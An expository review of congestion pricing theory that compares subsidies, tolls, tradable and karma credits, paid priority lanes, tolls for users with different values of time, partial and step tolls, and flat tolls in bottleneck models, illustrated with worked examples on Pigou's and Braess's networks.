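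In *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games*, Ferguson, Brown and Marden (2021) compare subsidies and tolls under the same limit: the payment on each link may not exceed a given fraction of the link's latency. In Pigou's network, the toll of 1/2 equals the whole latency of the narrow road at the optimum, while the subsidy is only half the latency of the wide road. They prove that in any network, if all users respond to money alike, the best subsidies within such a limit do at least as well as the best tolls. Users only compare routes, so multiplying latency plus toll by the same positive number on every link changes nobody's choice. The sum can therefore be scaled down until it is no greater than the latency alone on any link, which turns the tolls into subsidies that produce the same flow and stay within the limit.

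If tolls and subsidies can be at most half of a link's latency, subsidies achieve the optimum in every network with linear latency functions, while the best tolls that depend only on each link's own latency function leave a price of anarchy of up to 1.07. On a link with latency ax + b, where x is the traffic, the optimal subsidy pays each user b/2, half the travel time on the empty link. Each user's cost is then ax + b/2, half of the 2ax + b they would bear with a marginal-cost toll. An authority can set this subsidy without counting the traffic, because it needs to know only how long each link takes when empty.

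Tolls work better than subsidies when some users are more sensitive to payments than others. In one of Ferguson and colleagues' examples, half of the users are four times as sensitive as the other half, and total latency without incentives is 46 percent above the optimum. Marginal-cost tolls reduce the excess to 4 percent. Subsidies that would work as well as these tolls if users were identical reduce it only to 32 percent. As the permitted payments grow, tolls can entirely remove the effect of differences in sensitivity, but subsidies that depend only on each link's own latency function cannot.

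A subsidy for avoiding a road wastes money on people who would have avoided it anyway, unless the payer knows who would otherwise have driven there. In a series of experiments in the Netherlands, selected travellers could earn 2 to 7 euros a day by staying off the road at peak times. According to a review, *Introducing Spitsmijden* (the Dutch word for avoiding the peak), about 20 to 50 percent of participants changed their behaviour, for example by leaving at another time or taking another route. Because the participants were picked for a trial, these results do not show what would happen if everyone could claim the money.

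### Tradable credits

Credits let users pay each other. In Yang and Wang's scheme (*Managing network mobility with tradable credits*, 2011), a planner hands out travel credits, sets how many each link requires, and lets travellers trade them. In Pigou's network, the planner could give everyone half a credit and require one credit for the narrow road, so that half of the users can take it. At a price of 1/2 per credit, a user of the narrow road has a travel time of 1/2 and buys half a credit for 1/4, while a user of the wide road has a travel time of 1 and sells half a credit for 1/4. Both have a total of 3/4, as with a toll and an equal refund, but no money passes through the authority.

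For this reason, Brands, Verhoef and colleagues (2020), in *Tradable permits to manage urban mobility*, consider tradable permit schemes more likely than road pricing to win political support. As with a fixed toll, the planner has to know the optimal flow, but must also run a market.

Credits and tolls are equivalent when the planner can predict conditions, but *Analysis and Design of Tradable Credit Schemes under Uncertainty* gives a numerical example in which their results differ when supply or demand is uncertain. Under a fixed toll, traffic varies with conditions, whereas credits fix the traffic, so their price varies instead. Which is better depends on what changes. Suppose an accident doubles the latency of Pigou's narrow road to 2x. The optimum now sends only a quarter of the users there, and a constant toll of 1/2 achieves this. Credits still admit half of the users, their price falls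 to zero, and total latency is 1 instead of 7/8.

Suppose instead that the narrow road has latency x⁴ and that roadworks raise the wide road's latency from 1 to 3/2. The credits hold traffic on the narrow road at 0.67, close to the new optimum of 0.74, and total latency is 0.63. A constant toll lets that traffic rise to 0.91, where delay climbs steeply, and total latency is 0.77. When a road's latency rises steeply with traffic, having the wrong amount of traffic on it adds a lot of latency, which favours credits.

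Later work allows for users who value time differently. *Properties of the Multiclass Traffic Network Equilibria Under a Tradable Credit Scheme* describes credit schemes that produce a chosen flow, such as the system optimum, when users have many different values of time. *Tradable credit schemes for managing bottleneck congestion and modal split* shows that, in a model with one road bottleneck and a competing transit line, credits leave nobody worse off whenever they achieve the system optimum. That guarantee does not extend to larger networks, where equal allotments of credits can fail in the same way as equal refunds because some trips need more credits than others.

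Tests so far have been small. Brands and colleagues designed a complete permit market and tested it in an experiment. In *Pcoins for parking*, Brands, Verhoef and Knockaert (2021) then ran an eight-week scheme in which staff at a Dutch employer traded parking permits. Charging is much easier in a car park than on a city's roads, because a car park has a single owner and a gate.

### Karma

If people can sell their credits, high earners will still buy their way onto the fast road. Karma credits prevent this because nobody can trade them for money. *CARMA* (Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues, 2022) proposes them for commuters who pass the same bottleneck every morning. The operator reserves part of the road as a fast lane and admits only as many cars as can pass without a queue. Commuters bid karma for a place at a particular time. The highest bidders get in and give up the karma they bid, which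 the operator shares equally among all commuters at the end of the day. Anyone who takes the slow lane on an ordinary day therefore has more karma to bid on a day when being late would matter.

The operator needs to know the capacity of the fast lane but not what anyone's time is worth, because commuters account for that in their bids. Elokda and colleagues prove that if everyone wants to arrive at the same time, every group of commuters is better off than with no scheme. The slow lane is never worse than the road was before, and everyone sometimes uses the fast lane. If commuters differ only in income, there is also an equilibrium in which rich and poor benefit equally, relative to how much they value their time.

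In a simulation with 9,000 commuters whose urgency varies from day to day, karma and the best toll on the fast lane both reduce queuing by about 20 percent. Their effects differ when a fifth of commuters are high earners who value their time six times as highly as the rest. With the toll, the high earners fill the fast lane and never queue, while the others queue for 37 minutes on average, as long as they would without a toll. With karma, both groups queue equally long, and the average queuing time across all commuters is the same as with the toll.

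Two choices in this comparison favour karma. First, nobody gets a refund from the toll revenue, although an equal refund would leave the low earners better off too. Second, Elokda and colleagues measure each person's delay against that person's own average value of time, on the grounds that money means different things to rich and poor. An economist who adds up costs in dollars would rate the toll higher in the example with two incomes, because it gives the fast lane to the people who would pay most for it.

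Karma is harder to understand than a toll, and people who rarely need to bid can hoard it. In one simulation, 2 percent of commuters wanted to arrive before the congestion began. They never had to bid and would have ended up with all the karma, so the researchers capped each person's balance at three times the average.

*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary people can handle such a system. In the experiment, 400 online participants played an abstract bidding game in groups of 20, with 50 rounds per group. In each round, the computer paired players at random, told each player how much winning was worth to them that round, and gave the points to the higher bidder. Players earned real money for their points.

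About 90 percent of participants did better than they would have under random allocation, and most of the rest had stopped playing. But the gains were modest. The typical group scored 5 percent more than under random allocation when urgent rounds were common and 9 percent more when they were rare, whereas perfect bidding would have raised scores by about 33 and 50 percent. The most common mistake was to bid too much when little was at stake. Outside the laboratory, the closest precedent is a system in which American food banks bid "shares" for donated food. It has increased participation, but food banks are organisations that bid every day, not commuters.

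### Paid priority

Airports and some websites let customers pay to go first and serve everyone else for free. *Selfish routing games with priority lanes* (Li, Skopalik and Uetz, 2026) applies this to every link of a network. In this model, users travel along a link one after another, and those who pay its fee go before those who do not, delaying them further. On Pigou's narrow road, the first user takes no time and the last takes 2x, so the average is x as before.

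Li and colleagues prove that for linear latency functions, setting the fee on each link to the marginal-cost toll at the optimum minimizes total latency. The fee on the narrow road is then 1/2. If half of the users take this road and all of them pay, each spends 1/2 in time and 1/2 in fees. A user who refused to pay would go last and take 1 unit of time, so refusing saves nothing. This is the only equilibrium, because if fewer people used the road, it would be faster than the wide road even without priority, and more people would come.

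Li and colleagues present priority as a voluntary alternative to compulsory tolls, which the public often resists. But in Pigou's network, everyone on the narrow road ends up paying for priority, and user cost is 1, the same as with the toll. In Braess's network it is 2, the same as with marginal-cost tolls. A toll on the connecting link can lower user cost there to 3/2, but selling priority on that link can't, because crossing it takes no time and nobody would pay to go first. The operator also needs the same information to run the priority scheme as to set a fixed toll.

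Charging the same fee on every link would be simpler but can bring almost no benefit. Li and colleagues imagine many copies of Pigou's narrow road next to one wide road, with one unit of traffic for each copy. Every copy takes x from end to end, but the first consists of a single link, the second of 2 links, the third of 4, and so on. The right fee per link is 1/2 on the first copy, 1/4 on the second and 1/8 on the third. If all links charge 1/4, going first on a link saves no more than the fee from the third copy on, so nobody pays there and each of those copies fills up with a full unit of traffic. A much lower fee would suit the copies with many links but add up to almost nothing on the others. With enough copies, every uniform fee leaves the price of anarchy as close as one likes to 4/3, its value without fees. Offering priority on only some of the links does not help.

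## Can one toll suit people who value time differently?

A driver who values an hour at $60 would pay a $10 toll to save 10 minutes, while a driver who values it at $20 would pay the toll only to save at least 30 minutes. The proof that marginal-cost tolls produce the optimum does not cover this case, because it assumes all users have the same toll sensitivity.

Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003), in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, drop that assumption. In their model, user a has a toll sensitivity α(a) and chooses the route p with the lowest value of

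ℓₚ(f) + α(a) · τₚ

where τₚ is the sum of the tolls along the route. A user who would accept 3 more minutes of travel to avoid paying $1 has a sensitivity of 3 minutes per dollar, and so values an hour at $20. The higher a user's α, the less that user will pay to save time.

The standard derivation makes each user bear the delay they cause others, x · ℓ′(x), measured in units of time. The authority therefore has to charge a user with sensitivity α(a) a toll of x · ℓ′(x)/α(a), which differs from user to user. In Pigou's network at the optimum, the delay to others on the narrow road is 1/2, so a user with α = 1 would pay 1/2 and a user with α = 3 would pay 1/6. Transport researchers proposed personal tolls of this kind in the 1970s. To collect them, an authority would have to know every user's sensitivity, and all users would gain by claiming a high one.

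### A single toll on Pigou's narrow road

Suppose α is spread evenly from 1 to 3 and everyone on the narrow road pays the same toll τ. With x users on that road, a user prefers it if x + ατ is less than 1, so the least sensitive users take it and the most sensitive take the wide road. At the optimum, half the users are on each road, so the toll must make the median user, with α = 2, indifferent. The narrow road saves this user 1/2 in time, which a toll of 1/4 offsets because 2 · 1/4 = 1/2. With this toll, total latency is 3/4, the minimum possible.

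An authority that assumed α = 1 for everyone would charge 1/2. If x users then take the narrow road, the most sensitive of them has α = 1 + 2x, and this user is indifferent when

x + (1 + 2x)/2 = 1

which gives x = 1/4. Only a quarter of the traffic uses the narrow road, and total latency is 0.8125. Even this mistaken toll removes three-quarters of the excess latency, which was 0.25 without a toll.

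The right toll depends only on the user at the margin. If the most sensitive tenth of the users had α = 30, average sensitivity would more than double, but the right toll would still be 1/4. If roadworks raise the wide road's latency to 3/2, the optimum puts 3/4 of the users on the narrow road. The marginal user then has α = 2.5, and the toll has to be 0.3. In Braess's network, a toll on the connecting link has to keep everyone off it, so it depends on the least sensitive user. That user has α = 1, so the toll is 1/2, as before.

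When users value time differently, a toll on parallel roads can leave some of them better off even without a refund, which is impossible when all users are alike. With the toll of 1/4 in Pigou's network, a user of the narrow road has a cost of 1/2 + α/4, which ranges from 3/4 for the user least sensitive to the toll to 1 for the median user. Users of the wide road still have a cost of 1, so half of the users gain and nobody loses.

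### Do such tolls exist in every network?

The same reasoning works for any number of parallel roads. The authority ranks the roads by their latency at the optimum, reserves the fastest for the users least sensitive to tolls, and sets the difference in toll between each road and the next so that the user on the boundary is indifferent between them. In a larger network, routes share links, so the authority cannot set the toll on each route separately. But Cole and colleagues proved that optimal tolls exist in every network with one origin and one destination if every user has some sensitivity to tolls.

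Without this condition, tolls can fail. If employers pay the tolls of 60 percent of the users in Pigou's network, those users ignore the toll, and no toll can bring the traffic on the narrow road down to half.

The proof begins with a rule for correcting tolls. Let fₑ be the traffic on link e at the equilibrium under the current tolls, and gₑ the traffic on it at the optimum. The rule raises the toll where there is too much traffic and lowers it where there is too little:

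new τₑ = τₑ + fₑ/gₑ − 1

but never takes a toll below 0 or above a high ceiling T. A small change in the old tolls causes only a small change in the new ones. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one set of tolls unchanged. Under these tolls, each link either carries exactly the optimal traffic, or carries too much at the toll T, or carries too little at a toll of 0.

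The harder part is to rule out the last two possibilities. If T is large enough, tolls outweigh any difference in travel time, so users should avoid a link that charges T if underused free links lead around it. But the overcrowded and underused links could lie anywhere. Cole and colleagues therefore put the nodes in an order in which traffic always moves forward, and cut the network between successive nodes. All the traffic has to cross each cut, so any cut that an overcrowded link crosses must also contain an underused link, which is free. By chaining these free links together, they show that reaching the far end of the overcrowded link costs at most two-thirds of T more in tolls than reaching its near end. Yet users would take that link only if the difference were at least eleven-twelfths of T. This contradiction rules out both possibilities, so the only tolls left are those under which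 every link carries its optimal traffic.

The theorem does not show how to find the tolls, and applying the rule repeatedly may not lead to them. In Pigou's network with no tolls, everyone takes the narrow road, so the rule sets a toll of 1 there. Everyone then switches to the wide road, and the rule moves the toll to that road. Everyone switches back, the toll moves back too, and the cycle never ends.

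If users fall into finitely many types, each with its own sensitivity, every equilibrium under optimal tolls has the lowest possible total latency. For a continuous range of sensitivities, Cole and colleagues knew of such a result only for parallel links, from earlier work by Milchtaich. In other networks, they could not rule out a second equilibrium with higher total latency under the same tolls.

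### Turning link prices into tolls

For finitely many types and convex latency functions, Cole and colleagues described all optimal tolls by a short list of linear inequalities. A computer can solve these efficiently and can also find the optimal tolls that collect the least money. However, the inequalities depend on how much traffic of each type uses each link at the optimum. Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian (2004) objected in *Tolls for heterogeneous selfish users in multicommodity networks and generalized congestion games* that the same optimal flow can divide among the types in many ways, and perhaps only one of them occurs once the tolls are in place.

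Fleischer and colleagues found a method that does not require this division, and that proves that the tolls exist without a fixed-point theorem. It also covers any number of origins and destinations. Karakostas and Kolliopoulos (2004), in *Edge Pricing of Multicommodity Networks for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, independently extended the existence result in the same way. Both proofs use linear programming, which finds the lowest value of a linear function under linear constraints. The method of Fleischer and colleagues has four steps:

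1. Compute the optimal flow, and record the traffic and the travel time on each link.
2. Keep these travel times fixed, and treat the recorded traffic on each link as its capacity.
3. Assign the users to routes within these capacities so that the total money value of their travel time is as low as possible.
4. Charge each link's users the price of its capacity, which is the amount by which the total in step 3 would fall per extra unit of room on the link.

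Suppose again that half of the users in Pigou's network value a unit of time at $10 and half at $30. Both roads have a capacity of 1/2, and the cheapest assignment gives the narrow road to the second group. More room on the narrow road would let users from the first group move there and save half a unit of time, worth $5 to each, while less room would force out users from the second group, at a cost of $15 each. Any toll between $5 and $15 therefore produces the optimum. When sensitivities are spread evenly from 1 to 3, neighbouring users have no such gap between them, and 1/4 is the only toll that works if the wide road is free.

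These prices work as tolls because, in the cheapest assignment, every user is on a route with the lowest sum of time value and prices, which is the condition for a user equilibrium under the tolls. If another route had a lower sum for some user, moving them there would lower the total by more than the capacity they take up is worth, so the assignment would not have been the cheapest.

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (2021) gives a short argument that, at the optimum, the cheapest assignment uses every link's full capacity, so the real travel times match the fixed ones. An assignment that left capacity unused would put less traffic on one link and no more on any other, so its total latency would be below the minimum.

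The same argument covers many other goals. Fleischer and colleagues show that if a measure never falls when a link gets busier, such as the longest travel time in the network, tolls can produce any flow that minimises it. Guo and Yang (2009), in *User Heterogeneity and Bi-criteria System Optimum*, add that an authority can produce any flow if it can also pay subsidies on some links.

These results treat congestion as steady. In *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows*, Graf, Harks and Schwarz (2026) extend them to traffic and tolls that vary over time. Such tolls can produce any traffic pattern that lasts for a limited time if all users have the same destination and care about travel time and tolls, every link takes some time to cross, and no traffic leaves the destination after reaching it. For several destinations, the result depends on a further mathematical condition, which they have not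 shown to hold in general.

### How much optimal tolls cost users

Tolls that minimise total latency can cost users far more than the travel time that remains. If the latency of Pigou's narrow road is x raised to the power p, the lowest total latency approaches zero as p grows. Yet if all users have α = 1 and get no refund, their cost with the optimal toll is still 1. With α spread from 1 to 3 and p large, it falls only to about 2/3, because a toll near 1/3 is needed to keep the few most sensitive users off the narrow road, and almost everyone else pays it.

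Cole and colleagues asked when user cost can stay within a fixed multiple ρ of total latency in every network. Arrange the users from the least to the most sensitive, with positions from 0 to 1. If α varies smoothly, the condition is that

∫₀ᶻ α(a) da ≤ (ρ − 1) · α(z) · (1 − z)

for every z between 0 and 1. Two roads are enough to see why. Suppose the optimum puts a share z of the users on a road that takes almost no time, and the rest on a road that takes 1. Total latency is then about 1 − z. To make the user at position z indifferent, the toll has to be 1/α(z), and its burden on those who pay it is the integral divided by α(z). The condition limits this burden to ρ − 1 times the total latency. Cole and colleagues proved that if it holds, tolls can achieve the optimum within this limit in every network with one origin and destination.

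Few populations satisfy this condition. A population with α(a) = 1/(1 − a)² satisfies it with ρ = 2. The user at the 90th percentile is then 100 times as sensitive as the least sensitive user, and the user at the 99th percentile is 10,000 times as sensitive. A tiny toll deters these highly sensitive users and costs the others almost nothing. If sensitivity has any upper limit, as it does whenever there are finitely many types with finite sensitivities, no value of ρ is high enough.

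### Minutes or money

Total latency counts every traveller's minutes equally. Economists usually weight each minute by what the traveller would pay to save it, and this can change which flow is best.

In an example from Guo and Yang, two groups can use the same congestible road, and each also has its own detour. The first group has 2.6 units of users, who value a unit of time at 1 and have a detour that takes 40. The second has 2 units of users, who value a unit of time at 4 and have a detour that takes 25. Total latency is lowest when the first group takes the road, because its detour is longer, and the second group takes its detour. Total latency is then 73.0, and the money value of the time spent is 223.0. The money value is lowest when the second group takes the road and the first takes its detour. It then falls to 139.2, but total latency rises to 112.8.

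Guo and Yang credit Yang and Huang's *The multi-class, multi-criteria traffic network equilibrium and systems optimum problem* (2004) with showing that a single set of link tolls can achieve either goal. Guo and Yang extend this result to every compromise in which neither measure can improve without making the other worse. They also limit how much the two goals can conflict. Total latency at the money optimum is some multiple of its minimum, and the money value at the time optimum is some multiple of its own minimum. The product of these two multiples is never more than the highest value of time divided by the lowest. In the example, the multiples are 1.55 and 1.60, so their product is about 2.5, below the limit of 4.

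Marginal-cost pricing works with a single toll on each link if the goal is to minimise the money value of travel time. The delay a driver causes costs the others the same amount of money whoever the driver is, so everyone on a link should pay the same. The toll is the slope ℓ′(x) multiplied by the sum of the values of time of all users on the link. Fleischer and colleagues credit this result to Dial. In Pigou's network with α from 1 to 3, where a user's value of time is 1/α, the toll is about 0.31 instead of 0.25. The higher toll puts 43 percent of users on the narrow road instead of half, and raises the money value of the time saved by only 2 percent.

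The money value of travel time is a poor guide to welfare when people value time differently because of their income rather than their urgency. A planner who minimises the total money value of travel time gives the fast road to the rich. Minimising total latency avoids this but ignores real differences in urgency. Guo and Yang note that total latency is also a rough measure of vehicle emissions.

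The money optimum can also be harder to reach, because the problem is no longer convex. For example, suppose one unit of users shares two identical roads with latency x, and half of them value time at 1 and half at 3. If both groups split evenly between the roads, travel times and Dial's tolls are the same on both, so nobody has a reason to switch. The money value of travel time is then 1, but it would be 0.96 if 5/12 of a unit, all from the second group, used one road and everyone else used the other. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (Fujishima, 2025) shows that tolls that always equal the current cost of delay to others may therefore fail to lead traffic to the optimum.

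### What the authority has to know

When sensitivities differ, the authority needs more than a traffic count and the link's latency function to set a toll that adjusts to traffic. To minimise total latency, it also needs to know the sensitivity of the users at the margin, and which users those are changes with conditions. To minimise the money value of that latency, it needs to know how much the users on each link value their time.

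Fujishima suggests that planners could estimate the distribution from wage data, by dividing workers into income bands and using the median wage in each band as its value of time. Even then, the planner sees only the total traffic on each route, so Fujishima sets tolls as if the users on each route were mixed in the same proportions as at the money optimum. This assumption is usually wrong at first, but he proves that, under certain conditions, traffic from two groups on a simple network still settles at the optimum. Wages are an imperfect guide, since the same person may be in a hurry one day and not the next. An authority that does not know the sensitivities can still limit the loss, but it cannot guarantee the optimum in every network.

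## How much is lost with tolls on few roads or at fixed rates?

Marginal-cost tolls would apply to every congested road and change with traffic. Most real schemes charge at a few bridges, lanes or entrances to a city centre, often at one rate all morning. How much of the benefit they keep depends on what drivers can do instead of paying: take a free road, travel at another time, take the train or stay at home.

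### A toll next to a free road

In Pigou's network, a toll on the narrow road alone achieves the optimum, because the wide road never gets congested. An authority that may toll only the wide road cannot improve the traffic, since everyone already avoids that road.

If the free road also gets congested, traffic that leaves the tolled road causes delay there, so the toll should be lower than the full marginal-cost toll. When the tolled road has latency x and the free road has latency 1 + y, a toll of 1/2 keeps total latency at its minimum of 0.875. The full marginal-cost toll of 3/4 diverts too many users, and total latency is 0.906.

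One toll is enough here because everyone has to travel. When people can stay at home, the authority has to control both the split between the roads and the number of trips, and a single toll cannot optimize both. Suppose that each of two roads has a latency equal to its traffic, and that the values 3 units of potential users place on the trip are spread evenly between 0 and 3 units of time. Without tolls, each road carries 1 unit of traffic and takes 1 unit of time, and those who value the trip at less than 1 stay at home. Welfare, the value of the trips minus total latency, is 2. Marginal-cost tolls of 3/4 on both roads raise it to 2.25.

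If the authority tolls only one of the roads, half of the users who leave it because of the toll move to the free road and the other half stay at home. With x users on the tolled road and y on the free one, each user who leaves spares the others a delay of x but on average adds a delay of y/2 on the free road. The best toll is therefore x − y/2, which equals 3/11.

| Toll | Traffic on the tolled road | Traffic on the other road | Welfare |
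|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3/4 on both roads | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 3/11 on one road | 0.82 | 1.09 | 2.05 |
| 3/4 on one road | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.91 |

The best single toll is little more than a third of the marginal-cost toll and brings less than a fifth of the gain. Charging 3/4 on one road is worse than charging nothing, but it earns the most revenue on that road, so a private owner would choose it.

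*Product Differentiation on Roads* (Verhoef and Small, 2003) reviews earlier models of a toll road beside a free one, which show the same pattern of low tolls, small gains and harmful profit-seeking. In the paper's own model, two parallel roads lead into a shared one, and drivers' values of time follow a distribution estimated for the morning peak. A revenue-maximising toll is almost always worse than no toll, unless the tolled road is much faster than the free one when both are empty.

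Partial tolls are more useful when drivers differ in how much they value speed, because those in a hurry can buy a faster trip. In one study's base case, ignoring these differences would underestimate the benefit of tolling one of the parallel roads by a factor of nine. The benefit is also much larger if the authority tolls most of the capacity and leaves a small part free than if it does the reverse. But tolling one road can help the drivers who care least and most about speed while hurting those in between.

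### Why the best tolls are hard to find

When only some links can have tolls, raising a toll may first make traffic worse and then better. *Taxing Subnetworks*, by Hoefer, Olbrich and Skopalik, gives an example in which 1.87 units of traffic can use two roads with latency x and a third with latency 1 + x. Only one of the two faster roads can have a toll. Without it, traffic splits evenly between those two, and total latency is 1.741. A small toll raises total latency to 1.750. At a toll of 0.13, the free fast road becomes slow enough for some users to try the third road, and total latency falls again, reaching 1.741 at a toll of 0.25. Above 0.25, it only rises. A program that adjusts a toll in small steps can therefore get stuck at a local minimum and miss a lower one.

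Hoefer and colleagues use such examples to prove that finding the best tolls is NP-hard, even with linear latency functions and only two origin-destination pairs. They build a chain of small networks, each with two best tolls, 0 and some whole number. They then add a second group of users, so that total latency reaches its minimum only if the tolls add up to half the sum of those whole numbers. Anyone who could find the best tolls could therefore also tell whether a list of numbers divides into two parts with equal sums, a known NP-hard problem. In *Computing Optimal Tolls with Arc Restrictions and Heterogeneous Players*, Jelinek, Klaas and Schäfer (2014) show that the problem is NP-hard even with one origin and one destination if users differ in toll sensitivity and each link has an upper limit on its toll.

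Bonifaci, Salek and Schäfer (2010) found in *On the Efficiency of Restricted Tolls in Non-atomic Network Routing Games* that tolls with upper limits can still reduce the price of anarchy significantly, provided the limits are not too tight on the roads where latency rises most steeply.

The problem is easier for parallel roads, such as the bridges into a city or the lanes of a motorway. Harks and colleagues reduce it to a single unknown, the amount of traffic on the free roads. At equilibrium, all the free roads in use have the same travel time. The authority can divide the remaining traffic among the tolled roads as it likes, as long as none of them is slower than the free roads, by setting each toll equal to the difference in travel time. A computer then only has to search for the best amount of free-road traffic. Hoefer and colleagues had solved this case for linear latency functions,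 and Harks and colleagues extend the solution to queueing functions and a slightly restricted form of the BPR function.

*Second-Best Congestion Pricing in General Networks* (Verhoef, 2000) presents a method for setting tolls on networks of any shape, where people may also stay at home. The method alternates between solving a set of linear equations for the best tolls at the current traffic and computing how traffic responds to them. Verhoef tested it on a ten-link network that roughly represents the morning peak around a city like Amsterdam. The network is detailed enough to represent a toll ring, an area licence, parking charges or a single paid lane.

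An authority may also be free to choose which roads to toll. Basu, Lianeas and Nikolova (2015), in *New Complexity Results and Algorithms for the Minimum Tollbooth Problem*, look for the smallest number of tolled roads that still produces the system optimum. In Braess's network, a toll on the connecting link is enough. They prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within about 14 percent of the smallest number. They also give an efficient exact method for networks built only by joining parts end to end or side by side. This excludes Braess's network. If the number of tolled roads is limited in advance, Harks and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can keep total latency within any constant factor of the best possible unless P = NP.

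### Tests on real street networks

These proofs concern worst-case networks. Harks and colleagues also tested tolls on eight networks from the research literature and from Berlin, most of them based on real cities. They first computed the system optimum and identified the roads that carry more traffic at equilibrium than at the optimum. From these, they chose the roads where an extra driver delays others most. Their program then raised the toll on chosen roads that still had too much traffic and lowered it on those that had too little, in ever smaller steps. The table shows how far total latency remained above the optimum.

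| Network | Links | No tolls | 10 tolled links | 25 tolled links | 50 tolled links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin-Friedrichshain | 523 | 9.4% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Berlin-Mitte | 2,935 | 6.7% | 5.7% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| Switzerland | 6,334 | 5.4% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Berlin-Prenzlauer Berg | 749 | 4.9% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Berlin-Tiergarten | 766 | 2.8% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
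| Sioux Falls | 76 | 2.5% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Anaheim | 914 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Winnipeg | 2,836 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

In Friedrichshain, tolls on 5 percent of the links remove almost all of the excess latency. The choice of links matters a lot, because tolls on 25 randomly picked links there leave an average excess of 8.5 percent. The two largest networks need more tolls, but even in Berlin-Mitte, tolls on 50 of the almost 3,000 links remove more than half of the excess.

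The tests favour partial tolls in one respect, because every simulated driver has to make the trip. This rules out the loss in the example with two identical roads, where one toll could not control both route choice and the number of trips. *Finding second-best toll locations and levels by relaxing the set of first-best* (Ekström, 2014) addresses the harder problem of maximising welfare in large urban networks. It starts from the tolls that would be optimal if every link could have one, instead of solving directly for locations and toll levels.

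### The rush hour as a queue

Drivers can also avoid congestion by travelling earlier or later, which a model with steady traffic leaves out. In the bottleneck model, which the economist William Vickrey published in 1969, drivers choose when to travel, and a road such as a bridge lets through at most a fixed number of cars per hour. Any excess cars wait in a queue.

Suppose that 6,000 drivers all want to cross a bridge at 9:00 and that it can carry 3,000 cars an hour. Crossing early costs a driver $6 per hour, crossing late costs $24 per hour, and waiting in the queue costs $12 per hour. The bridge needs two hours to serve everyone. At equilibrium, all drivers bear the same cost, since otherwise some would change their departure time. The first driver meets no queue and is only early, while the last meets no queue and is only late. Their costs are equal if the first crosses at 7:24 and the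 last at 9:24:

1.6 hours × $6 = 0.4 hours × $24 = $9.60

The driver who crosses at exactly 9:00 waits 48 minutes, which also costs $9.60. The total cost to drivers is $57,600, half from waiting and half from being early or late.

The waiting is pure waste, because the bridge carries 3,000 cars an hour with or without a long queue. A toll can replace it, starting at zero at 7:24, rising by $6 per hour to $9.60 at 9:00, and falling back to zero by 9:24. Drivers then cross at the same times as before, but they leave home later and drive straight onto the bridge. Each driver's cost including the toll is still $9.60, so nobody is worse off even before any refund. The total social cost, which leaves out tolls but includes the cost of being early or late, halves to $28,800, and the authority collects the other $28,800.

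If everyone has to drive across this bridge, a flat toll (one that stays the same throughout the rush hour) has no effect on the queue, because it adds the same amount to the cost of crossing at any time.

### Tolls that change in steps

An authority can approximate the ideal toll by changing the charge a few times in a morning. *Queueing at a bottleneck with single- and multi-step tolls* (Laih, 1994) calculates how much of the queue this removes. The best one-step toll for the bridge is $4.80 from 8:12 to 9:12 and nothing at other times. On a graph of the toll against the time of day, the ideal toll is a triangle and the step toll is a rectangle inside it. The uncovered area of the triangle is the cost of the waiting that remains.

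The largest such rectangle covers half of the triangle, so one step removes half of the queuing, and the total social cost is $43,200. Two steps, with charges of $3.20 and $6.40, remove two-thirds of the queuing. In general, the best toll with m steps removes m/(m + 1) of the queuing that the ideal toll would remove. The first few steps therefore bring most of the benefit. Four steps remove 80 percent, and five more raise this only to 90 percent.

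Drivers have a reason to wait when the toll is about to drop suddenly. Someone who reaches the bridge at 9:11 can save $4.80 by stopping for a minute, at a cost of 60 cents in waiting and lateness. *Step tolling with bottleneck queuing congestion* therefore adds a model in which late drivers slow down or stop just before the toll point until the charge falls. The benefit of a step toll depends in part on how drivers behave when the toll changes. In *Queuing Pricing with Time-Varying and Step Tolls*, Laih (2025) finds that a period of such avoidance precedes every change in a step toll but does not occur under the ideal toll.

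### Flat tolls when there is a train

A flat toll becomes useful once drivers have an alternative. *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (Jalota, Di and Elmachtoub, 2026) adds public transport to the bottleneck model and assumes that people's preferred crossing times are spread evenly over a period. It compares flat tolls with dynamic tolls, which vary over the rush hour. It sets the flat tolls to maximise revenue rather than minimise social cost, partly because cities such as New York use tolls to pay for public transport.

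Their formulas apply easily to the bridge. Suppose that the 6,000 people want to cross at times spread evenly over one hour, and that taking the train costs each of them $6 more than driving on an empty road. The last column of the table shows how much the social cost exceeds what it would be if everyone drove on an empty road.

| Toll | People who drive | Toll revenue | Extra social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
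| None | 4,875 | $0 | $30,375 |
| Flat toll of $6 | 3,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Dynamic, highest revenue | 3,938 | $20,813 | $13,781 |
| Dynamic, lowest social cost | 4,875 | $18,000 | $12,375 |

Without a toll, the queue grows until waiting costs $6, at which point the train is equally good. A flat $6 toll makes the train equally good with no queue. The model assumes that enough people still choose the bridge to fill it to capacity for the hour, and everyone else takes the train. This toll removes 69 percent of the avoidable cost. The rest remains because the bridge is empty before and after that hour, when a lower toll would attract people who now take the train.

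Jalota and colleagues prove that the best flat toll always earns at least half as much as the best dynamic toll. The flat toll earns at least two-thirds as much if the extra cost of the train is small or very large, which for this bridge means below $9.60 or above $28.80. A dynamic toll can gain little from the additional drivers it attracts when the extra cost is small, and almost everyone drives under either toll when the extra cost is very large.

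The guarantee for social cost fails more easily. The revenue-maximising flat toll keeps social cost within twice the minimum if, with no toll, at least one person would find the train as good as driving. On this bridge, the extra cost of the train must again be at most $9.60. If it is above $28.80, the most profitable flat toll leaves everyone driving and the queue unchanged, although it earns at least two-thirds of the maximum revenue. The extra social cost is then three times the minimum, and the multiple grows without limit as the capacity of the bridge approaches demand.

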